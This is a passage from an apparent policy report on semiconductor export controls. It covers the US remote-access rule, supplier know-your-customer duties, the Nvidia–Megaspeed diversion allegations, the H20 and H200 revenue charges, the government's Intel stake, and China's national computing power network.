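If 758 H200s each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, together they will perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years, so a customer below the threshold cannot practically train a model that large. The same chips running a finished model could write about 260 million answers a day, by the arithmetic in the first section, though slow memory would reduce that number in practice. The threshold is therefore strict for a developer of frontier models but allows a fairly large chatbot service.

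Operators cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips between buildings. If two data centres share work over a network and each rents 500 H200s to Chinese companies, their combined 15.8 million TPP is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. A data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian banks needs a licence before it starts renting that much capacity to ByteDance.

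The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, because officials decided that they do not pose the same threat. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models, so to use the exemption honestly, an operator has to learn something about its customer's work.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter files monthly reports. The US government may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

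One deal shows how much the three designs differ. Suppose a Malaysian company wants 20,000 H200s and plans to rent half of them to ByteDance for training language models. Under the Diffusion Rule, the order would have used 40% of Malaysia's allowance, unless the company had won a special authorisation. In the spring of 2026, the order would have needed no licence. It would now need one because the company is in Malaysia. It would also need one because the company plans to give ByteDance 13 times the significant amount, and this second requirement would apply even if the company were in Germany. If Microsoft placed the same order for its own Malaysian data centre, only the second requirement would apply.

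### Who wrote the rule and what it has done so far

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes its own rules. Treasury officials and the National Security Council drafted the rule on remote access and directed the work, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This matters because exporters will take their questions to BIS, whose staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that other people wrote.

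The bureau also put the rule into force before hearing from the public. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that such "interim final" rules are often used for emergencies. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold face restrictions on future supplies if they miss the February deadline for a licence. Shipments already on their way got up to 30 days' grace. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged, so operators may end up in court over business they had thought was legal.

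Early reports suggest that suppliers are losing business because of the rule. The largest figure is the $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business mentioned earlier. Suppliers could lose much more in Malaysia, where ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by CSIS. That would be enough for roughly 450,000 H100s if the buildings held nothing else, or almost 600 times the threshold. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the cancelled orders reduced China's computing power or merely moved to suppliers that check their customers less carefully.

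### Turning suppliers into enforcers

BIS does not have enough people to visit every data centre, so its rules make suppliers do much of the checking. Banks have long had a similar duty to verify who their customers are and to watch for and report suspicious payments. For chips, "know your customer" means finding out who owns the buyer, whether the buyer has a building and enough electricity for the machines, and who will use them. The November rule also places this duty on data centres and foundries. Foundries must treat an advanced processor as a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in certain countries.

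In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) describe four roles cloud providers could play as intermediaries between the government and AI developers: protecting models and hardware from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report about their work, and enforcing rules by refusing or ending service. A provider already has some of the information it would need, since it bills customers for the number of chips and hours they use. It can often infer from this whether a customer might be training a large model, without reading the customer's data.

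Cloud providers are better placed than chip sellers to carry out this duty, because they see their customers' usage every day and can stop it. A chip seller may have no contact with the final user. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors or cloud companies, which rent to their own customers. Each company in the chain may honestly vouch for the next one without any of them knowing who will use the chips.

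A seller can be liable under American export law even if nobody told it the truth about a customer. The law's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a regulator can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. This discourages wilful blindness, but companies must still often judge for themselves how many questions are enough.

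A chip seller often has a financial incentive to ask too few questions about its customers. Suppose an order is worth $100 million and would earn the seller a profit of $60 million. The seller thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the buyer will divert the chips, and investigators catch one diverted order in five. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, so the expected penalty is at most 0.25 × 0.2 × $200 million, or $10 million. Even if investigators caught every diverted order, the expected penalty would be no more than $50 million, which is still less than the profit, so fines alone would not stop the sale. Prison sentences or the loss of the right to export might, but Washington would find it hard to take that right away from Nvidia while also promoting American chips around the world.

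Very heavy penalties cause a different problem. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2011) showed that banks facing high fines for failing to report suspicious transactions will report harmless ones too, until the important reports are lost among the rest. A cloud provider in the same position might report every customer with a Chinese surname or shareholder, or turn them away.

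### Nvidia and Megaspeed

In May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but CNAS's low estimate for 2024 is 10,000 diverted chips. Huang also pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, but smugglers can send machines that heavy by ordinary freight with false papers.

Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in November and since returned, took a different position at the Senate hearing in December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that stopping it requires industry and government to work together. This view is more realistic, but it also spreads responsibility more widely.

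Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Nvidia chips appear in several estimates of diversion. US officials suspect it of passing chips on, which it denies. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Hendrix notes that Jensen Huang had not disclosed a relationship with her. Jensen Huang said in his statement that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset. None of the allegations of diversion or spying has been proved.

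Huang also told the committee he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That may be true, but Nvidia's legal duty also depends on what the company had reason to suspect and whether it checked. The internal file on Megaspeed would be a better test, since it should show when Nvidia's staff first had doubts, what they asked, and whether the company kept shipping while it waited for answers. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

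Nvidia has since added a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, which may give security more weight inside the company but helps little when the concern is the chief executive's own connection to a customer. The board committee may matter more, because directors can overrule a chief executive. For that to work, compliance staff need to be able to bring a case to the committee without Huang's permission, and the committee needs the power to stop a sale.

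### What only a state can find out

A careful seller can compare an order with the size of the buyer's business, visit the data centre and count the machines. It can also notice when a new company orders more chips than its building has the electricity to run. Requests for repairs or software updates may show that a machine has moved. Nvidia has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

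But a seller can't intercept messages, force a foreign bank to open its records or ask the Malaysian police to search a warehouse. It also has no access to the government's intelligence. Huang testified that he never received a warning from US intelligence about Alice Huang. If officials did suspect her, Nvidia's compliance staff could hardly have acted on suspicions nobody had told them about. The government may have good reasons for keeping such suspicions secret, but it can't then expect the company to have the same suspicions.

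Suppliers cannot detect some kinds of evasion from their own records alone. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each rental would be under the threshold, and only an authority with records from all ten providers could see that the developer had 7,000. The chips would not work well together on one large training run, but they could run finished models or produce training data.

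Technology can help with the narrower problem of where a chip is. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location and to report signs of diversion to BIS. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message, since signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer. If the answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow answer is less informative, since the network may be busy.

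Location checks would make it much harder to lose track of 50,000 chips, but they can't identify a customer who logs in from Beijing to a machine that is where it should be. The provider has to check the customer's identity, and a government has to check that the provider does so. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The region includes four of the five countries that the November rule singled out. More officers there would probably find problems that another questionnaire from Nvidia would miss.

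### The cost to customers

Better checks require customers to give up some privacy. The January rule sends lists of remote users to the US government, and the exception for recommender systems gives providers a reason to look into what their customers run. A drug company may object to a cloud provider studying its computing patterns, especially if the provider also sells AI services. Collecting records of chips, hours and ownership is less intrusive than inspecting a customer's files, and those records are enough to enforce a limit on total computing power. Enforcing an exception based on the purpose of the work requires collecting more.

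Customer checks also cost proportionally more for small orders. If checking a customer's owners and premises costs $50,000, that is 0.04% of the price of 5,000 chips at $25,000 each, but 25% of the price of eight. A seller may reasonably decide that the small customer isn't worth checking. The Diffusion Rule at least let such buyers order up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence. Under the November rule, the main exclusion for the five countries depends on the buyer's nationality instead of the size of the order. An American cloud company can therefore put thousands of chips in São Paulo without a destination licence, while a Brazilian university that wants eight may need one unless another exception applies. BIS could check such a university once and publish the result, so that later sellers would not have to repeat the work.

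## State claims on a supplier's revenue, shares and output

Since August 2025 the US government has tried to influence chip suppliers' prices, ownership and production, which export licensing leaves to the companies. It has asked for part of Nvidia's revenue from China, taken a stake of about 10% in Intel, and made exporters certify that American buyers will not have to wait. The legal basis for these claims varies widely, and the demand for revenue had almost none at first.

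### The 15% share of H20 sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025). The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. According to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*, President Trump had first wanted 20%. The rate therefore seems to have come from bargaining rather than an estimate of the harm the chips might do.

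Nvidia had good reason to agree to share its H20 revenue with the government, because it could not export the chips without a licence. Before the government halted exports, Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the government's share of that would have been $1.1 billion. Nvidia would have kept the other $6 billion.

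The 15% revenue share faces a legal difficulty because the US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The government could reply that Nvidia was paying voluntarily for permission to export, as a driver pays for a licence. Tom's Hardware notes that arms manufacturers pay the State Department an annual fee, but a statute authorises that fee and the amount does not depend on what they sell. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo because it rose with the cargo's value and so did not match the cost of the services exporters used. A 15% share of revenue has the same weakness, since it rises with sales. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also weakens the voluntary-payment argument, because it prohibits fees for considering a licence application.

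The White House said it was still working out whether the arrangement was legal. Nvidia declined to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. The company also warned in a filing that such payments could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to make them. By the end of the year, the administration had a new plan that covered a better chip, set a higher rate and used a different legal route.

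### How an import tariff can tax an export

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the U.S. government. He imposed the charge by proclamation on January 14, 2026 (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security once the Commerce Department has investigated them.

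The United States can collect an import tariff on chips sold to China because they pass through US customs first. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia sends them to the United States, where a laboratory tests them and customs collects 25% of their value before they go on to China. Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim nearly all the duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. It also exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls mostly on chips that are re-exported. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the duty also applies when a company brings covered chips into the United States and then sells them to a customer in another country, such as Germany.

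This arrangement fits its official justification poorly. In its investigation, the Commerce Department found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and called this dependence a threat. A tariff meant to reduce dependence would normally apply to the chips Americans use, but this one exempts those and applies to chips bound for China, which do not make the United States any more dependent on Taiwan. An opponent could argue that it is an export tax collected at the port of entry. The government would probably cite a 1976 Supreme Court decision that upheld presidential fees on imported oil under the same law. But those fees were meant to reduce oil imports, so the precedent does not settle whether a president can use an import law to charge for exports.

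The tariff is also very narrow. One band covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200. A second band covers chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200, which fits AMD's MI325X. The tariff would not apply to a new chip with a TPP of 19,000, although officials could license it for China under the January rule. Nor does it apply to the H20, which is less powerful than the chips in either band, so the tariff did nothing to legalise the old 15% deal.

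So far the charge has raised little money. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. If importers paid duty on a value of $25,000 for each of the roughly 40,000 H200s thought to have entered mainland China by November, the total duty would be about $250 million. The H20 deal would have raised more than four times as much in a single good quarter. The real figure could be lower, since customs charges duty on the value declared at import, which may be less than the Chinese buyer pays.

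A tariff on the chips Americans use would involve far larger sums. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that computers worth $143.2 billion entered the United States in the first half of 2026 largely exempt from the duty. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to almost $36 billion. The Commerce Department was due to update the president on the data-centre market by July 1, 2026, to help him decide whether to change the tariff. It had not published an update by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. Its members include large cloud companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate deserves some caution. In September, Commerce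 Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would owe no duty under a wider tariff and that those that did not build there should expect one, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

### When a charge keeps chips at home

The tariff could also affect who gets a chip. Suppose Nvidia has one chip left to sell, and a Chinese buyer offers 100 while an American buyer offers 80. Without a tariff, Nvidia sells to the Chinese buyer. A 25% tariff leaves Nvidia with only 75 from that sale, so it sells to the American buyer instead. But if the American buyer offers 70, Nvidia still exports the chip, and 25 goes from Nvidia to the government.

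More generally, a charge at rate t changes where the chip goes only if

(1 − t) × foreign price < home price < foreign price

If a Chinese buyer offered 100 for a chip and an American offered 80, Nvidia would have kept 85 from the Chinese sale at the 15% rate of the H20 deal, and exported the chip. At 25% it would keep 75 and do better selling to the American. But the charge has the least effect on the buyers who want the chips most, because they will pay more to get them. Diverted chips have sold in China for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and a Chinese customer willing to pay 150 would leave Nvidia with 112.5 after the 25% charge.

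This result assumes a shortage of chips. If Nvidia can make another chip for less than 75, it will serve both customers, and the charge will not help the American buyer. The result also depends on the exemption for American data centres. If Washington ended it, Nvidia would keep 60 from the American sale and 75 from the Chinese one, so it would export the chip again unless the American buyer agreed to pay more. A wider tariff could therefore undo any priority the present one gives American buyers.

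### Setting a price or setting a quantity

Economists have a standard argument for charging companies for harm they cause to others. If each exported chip does 25 worth of harm to people outside the deal, a charge of 25 per chip makes the seller account for that harm, so only sales worth more than the harm go ahead. A limit on the number of chips could achieve the same result if officials knew exactly how much buyers wanted them.

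They usually don't know. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method does better when a regulator has to choose before it learns the true costs and benefits. For exports, his result looks like this:

Average advantage of a charge over a limit = σ² × (g − h) / 2g²

Here σ² is the variance of demand, a measure of how wrong the forecast is likely to be. The gain from one more exported chip shrinks at rate g as exports grow, while the harm from one more chip may grow, at rate h. A charge is better if g is larger than h, and a limit is better if h is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but does not change which method is better.

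For example, let q be exports in thousands of chips. The expected gain from one more chip is 100 − q, and the harm from it is 3q. Both equal 75 at 25,000 chips, so the government can either limit exports to 25,000 or charge 75 per chip. If each chip turns out to be worth 20 more to buyers than officials expected, exports stay at 25,000 under the limit but rise to 45,000 under the charge. Total harm here grows with the square of exports, so 80% more chips do more than three times the harm. If each chip is worth 20 less than expected, exports fall to 5,000 under the charge, and many worthwhile sales are lost. The charge does worse than the limit in both cases, but it would do better if every chip did the same harm, however many were exported.

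The choice for AI chips therefore depends on what officials fear. If they worry about China's total computing power, each H200 adds about as much as the last one, and a charge is defensible. If they worry about a weapons laboratory that needs only 2,000 chips, the first few sales do most of the damage, so that customer should get none, which no percentage charge can guarantee. A charge also favors customers with more money, and a military program may have more than a hospital. If demand rose because someone had found a military use for the chips, the charge would let the most through just when they had become more dangerous.

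Washington uses both methods for the H200. The January rule's limit on volume and the power to refuse buyers with military links serve national security, while the 25% charge mainly raises money.

### A government that earns from risky sales

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called the 15% deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls" in an Associated Press story published by Value the Markets as *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales*. Paying the Treasury does not make a chip safer if it is too dangerous to sell, and there is no security reason to charge for a chip that is safe.

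Weitzman's argument is a partial reply, because many harms are neither negligible nor intolerable, and a charge is a reasonable way to handle those. But the charge should then rise with the harm. The government did at least ask for less on the weaker H20 (15%) than on the H200 (25%), but it published no estimate of the harm with either figure.

Officials whose government earns from a sale also have a reason to approve it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. This does not show that money was the motive. The administration has also argued that the sales help American technology, and $250 million is a small sum for the federal government. The incentive would grow with the volume of sales. Three million H200s at $25,000 each would bring the government almost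 $19 billion, and an official who wanted to stop the sales for security reasons would have to justify the lost revenue. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill introduced in December 2025, would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed such exports, which would let people with no part in the deal review it first.

The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, also worries that if officials can choose which products and companies pay, a company with political influence can seek an exception that its competitors cannot get. A published tariff is better than a private deal in this respect because it applies the same technical limits to Nvidia and AMD. But the limits are so narrow that they almost single out specific products, and a small change to either band could exempt one company and not the other.

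### Washington's shares in Intel

Intel, unlike Nvidia, owns chip factories, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to build more of them in the United States. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in grants to Intel, most of it awarded under that law, into 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about 10% of the company.

The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business. In return, Intel got the grant money at once. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department attach terms to its awards, but it does not expressly authorize taking shares in exchange for a grant, so the legal basis is open to challenge.

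In a call about the deal, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to notes in court documents (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, drawing on reporting by WIRED). Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China.

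Intel's board minutes record that the proposed economic terms were not attractive. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion on the day the directors approved the deal, so Intel was giving them up for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already promised. Even if the directors had expected never to receive the grants, Intel could have raised more by selling the shares at the market price, if it had found enough buyers. The deal made sense for shareholders only if gaining the government's goodwill or avoiding its displeasure was worth a lot.

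Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in Delaware's federal court in April, alleging that the board gave in to extortion (*Paisner v. Tan et al*; Justia, 2026). Intel's lawyers say the directors negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the money. A judge will hear the case on December 10, 2026. The minutes support Paisner's claim that the board disliked the offer, but directors may reasonably accept a bad offer if they think refusing it would be worse. The court may have to decide whether the government was entitled to make refusal worse for Intel.

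Phillips (2026) reports in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that the government's Intel shares were worth $61 billion at the company's record close in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, still 2.75 times what the government paid. This profit does not show that the policy worked, because the policy was meant to keep advanced chip production in the United States, and a share price can rise for many other reasons.

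### What a shareholding adds

Governments have bought into struggling companies before. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government took stakes in two of Detroit's three big carmakers and most of Wall Street's key banks (Fortune, 2025). Critics of such rescues say they keep weak companies alive and punish better-run competitors. That criticism also applies to Intel, because it had fallen behind TSMC and had few outside customers for its factories.

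A serious argument for the government's stake in Intel is that Intel is the only American-owned company still developing the most advanced ways of making processors, and a customer choosing between Intel and TSMC has no reason to consider what the country would lose if Intel stopped. This is the dependency externality that Ding and Dafoe describe. But it justifies the grants Congress had already approved more than it justifies the shares, which brought Intel no money beyond those grants. Only the right to buy another 5% addresses the problem directly, because it would make selling off the factories more expensive.

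Intel also needed orders. By comparison, the Pentagon's investment in the rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California, combined an ownership stake with a ten-year purchase agreement, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). A guaranteed buyer gives a weak supplier a reason to expand that a change in shareholders does not. The use of government stakes has since spread to smaller chip companies. In December 2025 the Commerce Department announced plans to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing light sources for lithography, in return for a stake. This looks more like ordinary venture funding, because xLight would receive new money.

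Intel's competitors have reason to complain even if the government never uses its votes. The government sets tariffs on foreign-made chips while owning a $24 billion stake in Intel, which makes chips in the United States. It also licenses exports by Nvidia and AMD, which could both become large customers of Intel's factories. Nvidia bought 214.8 million Intel shares at $23.28 each in a deal that closed in December 2025. Outsiders cannot tell from the purchase alone whether it was a sound investment or a way to please the administration. A law that separated the people who manage the government's shares from those who set tariffs and grant licences would reduce the suspicion.

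A government can also influence a company without owning any of it. On November 22, 2026, Trump said he hoped Nvidia would bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive about a week earlier. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day, after an assessment that involved senior US officials. The directors may have wanted Huang back anyway, but a company that needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China has to listen to the president.

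### Serving American buyers first

Some members of Congress would rather control who gets the chips. The GAIN AI Act would make companies give American businesses priority for advanced AI chips over buyers in China and other countries of concern. The Senate put a version into its annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill in December. Mayer Brown still listed the act among pending legislation in January 2026. By then BIS had adopted much of the idea through the certifications in its H200 rule.

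The value of such a priority depends on the price. In the earlier example, Nvidia could offer its last chip to the American buyer for 100. The American, who values it at 80, would decline, and Nvidia would export the chip without breaking the rule. If the law made Nvidia accept 80, the American would get the chip and Nvidia would lose 20. A right to buy first therefore needs a rule about price, and officials would have to decide what a fair price for an AI chip is.

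One advantage of a priority rule over a charge is that it adjusts to the market. It stops nearly all exports to the countries it covers while American customers are waiting for chips, but almost none once supply catches up. It is therefore useful in a shortage but won't reliably keep chips from a hostile army, which could wait and buy them during the next glut.

### Would redirecting production give Americans more chips?

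In his CSIS essay *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that Nvidia cannot practically shift production between the H200 and its newest chip, Vera Rubin, so directing it to do so would achieve nothing. TSMC makes the H200 with an older process, and the two chips use different packaging and memory. Howell therefore rejects the assumption behind putting American buyers first, that an H200 for China takes the place of a chip for an American company.

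CNAS takes the opposite view, that making chips for China leaves less capacity to make chips for American buyers. Nvidia's shift of capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin in March 2026 supports this. Howell's essay says that Nvidia is "prioritizing capacity" for newer chips, which would be unnecessary if the two never competed. The comparison with Vera Rubin also leaves out Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which American companies were still buying. TSMC makes those with a process from the same family as the H200's, and they use the same generation of memory. Chips for China therefore do displace chips for American buyers, but at less than one for one, because a factory line cannot switch overnight and the designs need different amounts of each part.

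CNAS also doubts that any company can honestly certify that its exports take nothing from American customers while all AI chips draw on the same limited supplies. If that is right, the January rule requires a certification that Nvidia cannot honestly give during a shortage. BIS would do better to ask for figures on orders, waiting times and factory bookings, and judge for itself.

### What a president can order

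The strongest existing power over a company's output comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before all others. The company receives its normal price, and the act protects it if other customers sue over the delay. In 2020 the government used the act to order ventilators from General Motors.

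The act also allows broader control over who gets a material in the civilian market, but only if the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without badly disrupting the market. An order for 5,000 chips for the Pentagon would fit the act easily, but an order to serve OpenAI before ByteDance would be much harder to justify. Washington could tell Nvidia where to send finished chips, but it could not use the act to make the factories that produce them increase output, because those factories are in Taiwan.

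The courts have stopped a president who went further than Congress allowed. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the steel industry as a strike was about to close the mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no such power, even in wartime, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave it to him. Justice Robert Jackson added what became the standard test. A president has the most power when acting with the approval of Congress, less when Congress has been silent, and least when acting against its wishes. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

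Under Jackson's test, an order under the Defense Production Act would have a firm legal basis if it stayed within the act's terms. The H20 payment had the weakest basis, because Congress had forbidden licence fees. The Intel stake falls between the two, because Congress approved the grants but did not mention shares. The H200 tariff rests on an act of Congress, but it would be invalid if a court decided that it was really a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids and Congress cannot authorise.

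Unlike the steel companies in 1952, which went to court, Nvidia and Intel made deals. A company has little reason to challenge an arrangement, even an unlawful one, that lets it keep 85% of its Chinese revenue when it would otherwise have none. Competitors and taxpayers may have trouble showing that the arrangement harmed them directly enough to sue. Paisner's lawsuit therefore matters more than one shareholder's complaint normally would, since it may be one of the few ways to get a judge to review such a deal.

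### Security tool or industrial policy

These disputes reflect a more general one about what export controls are for. Howell wants them to remain a narrow security tool, and objects that Washington has also used them to raise revenue, promote domestic industry and gain concessions in trade talks. He points out that American agencies controlled prices and operations in transport and telecommunications in the mid-twentieth century, and that the country began to give this up in the 1970s because markets did better. That history is a good reason not to let officials plan Nvidia's production. It is less relevant to blocking a sale, because markets don't account on their own for the harm a chip might do in a rival's weapons.

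Howell would rely on market signals to guide Nvidia instead. But orders for the H200 depend on licences from Washington and permission from Beijing, so they don't reliably show what customers would buy without these restrictions. Through its licensing decisions, the US government already shapes Nvidia's plans, even when it doesn't tell the company what to do.

CNAS defends a wider role for the government, arguing that in a shortage it should see that each chip goes to its most valuable use, which means more for American researchers and allies and none for China. But officials would have to know which uses are most valuable. Others defend a wide role but would use it to sell more chips to China. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think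 tank that favours free markets, makes a calmer version of the same case in *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, arguing that strict controls push Chinese companies to build their own chips and sell them abroad.

According to Phenomenal World, the dispute came into the open after President Biden left office. Under Biden, security officials and technology companies could mostly support the same policy. When the Trump administration asked for advice on AI in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China leading American hardware. Within months, Huang had personally persuaded Trump to allow H20 sales again. The companies had begun to look abroad for growth, and the policy was now costing them money.

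Neither side of this dispute can easily accept the use of controls as bargaining chips. If Washington might trade a restriction away for rare earths, neither Chinese companies nor Nvidia can tell how long it will last. Allies that gave up their own sales to support the restriction would also have reason to feel cheated.

The test for strategic resources suggests judging each of the wider uses by the harm or benefit that the buyer and seller ignore. Suppose again that a Chinese company offers 100 for a chip and an American company offers 80. If the chip goes to the American company, the buyers and seller together lose 20 of value. That is worth doing if the Chinese company's use would do more than 20 of harm, or if the American company's use would bring others benefits that its offer leaves out, as a university's research might. If the chip would run an online shop in either country, the government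 has no such reason to intervene.

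## How China and countries without leading chipmakers direct supply

Chinese officials also call computing power strategic, but use the label to justify a different relationship with suppliers. While the US government mostly tells Nvidia whom it may sell to, the Chinese government plans where data centres go, influences whose chips they use, and sometimes stops Chinese companies from buying chips that the US has approved for sale. Most other governments have no chipmaker like Nvidia or Huawei to direct, so they have to choose whom to depend on and on what terms.

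### Who decides in Beijing

The Communist Party created its Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 and put Ding Xuexiang, the first-ranked vice-premier, in charge. Ding worked in materials research and science administration for nearly two decades, according to IGCC's *Reading the tea leaves on China's new Central Science and Technology Commission*. CSIS explains that he also heads a smaller party group on semiconductors, which approves mergers and funds research at companies working on "bottleneck technologies". Ding can therefore fund companies developing a component China lacks and also approve their mergers.

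This arrangement replaced a failed one from 2018, when the science ministry took over duties from 15 other state organisations and, in the view of CSIS, was overwhelmed by administrative work. Five years later the leadership moved many of those duties elsewhere and made the reduced ministry the commission's office. The commission also absorbed four older groups, which shifted power over technology from the State Council, China's cabinet, to the party, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*.

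Ministries still write the detailed plans. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies, including the central bank and the health commission, issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set targets for each year from 2023 to 2025. MIIT's later *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025) calls the whole electronics industry strategic and important to political and economic security. That category is as broad as the one Washington used for machine tools in 1986, and it does little to help officials decide which products need protection.

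### A national grid for computing power

Most of China's demand for computing power is in the east, while the cheap land and electricity are in the west. The government launched the National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to connect the two. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares it with earlier projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that in Inner Mongolia, electricity costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the air is cold enough to cool machines for nearly ten months a year, and data reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds.

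*China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes how the pooling works. Data centres report their capacity and workload to a monitoring system. When a customer submits a job, scheduling software picks a data centre based on how urgent the job is, what the customer will pay and which chips the job needs. Film rendering, for example, can wait for a distant machine, while remote surgery needs a fast connection.

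Pooling chips reduces the number needed when customers are busy at different times. Suppose one data centre needs 900 chips by day and 300 at night, and another needs the reverse. They would need 1,800 chips in total to operate separately, but only 1,200 if they shared.

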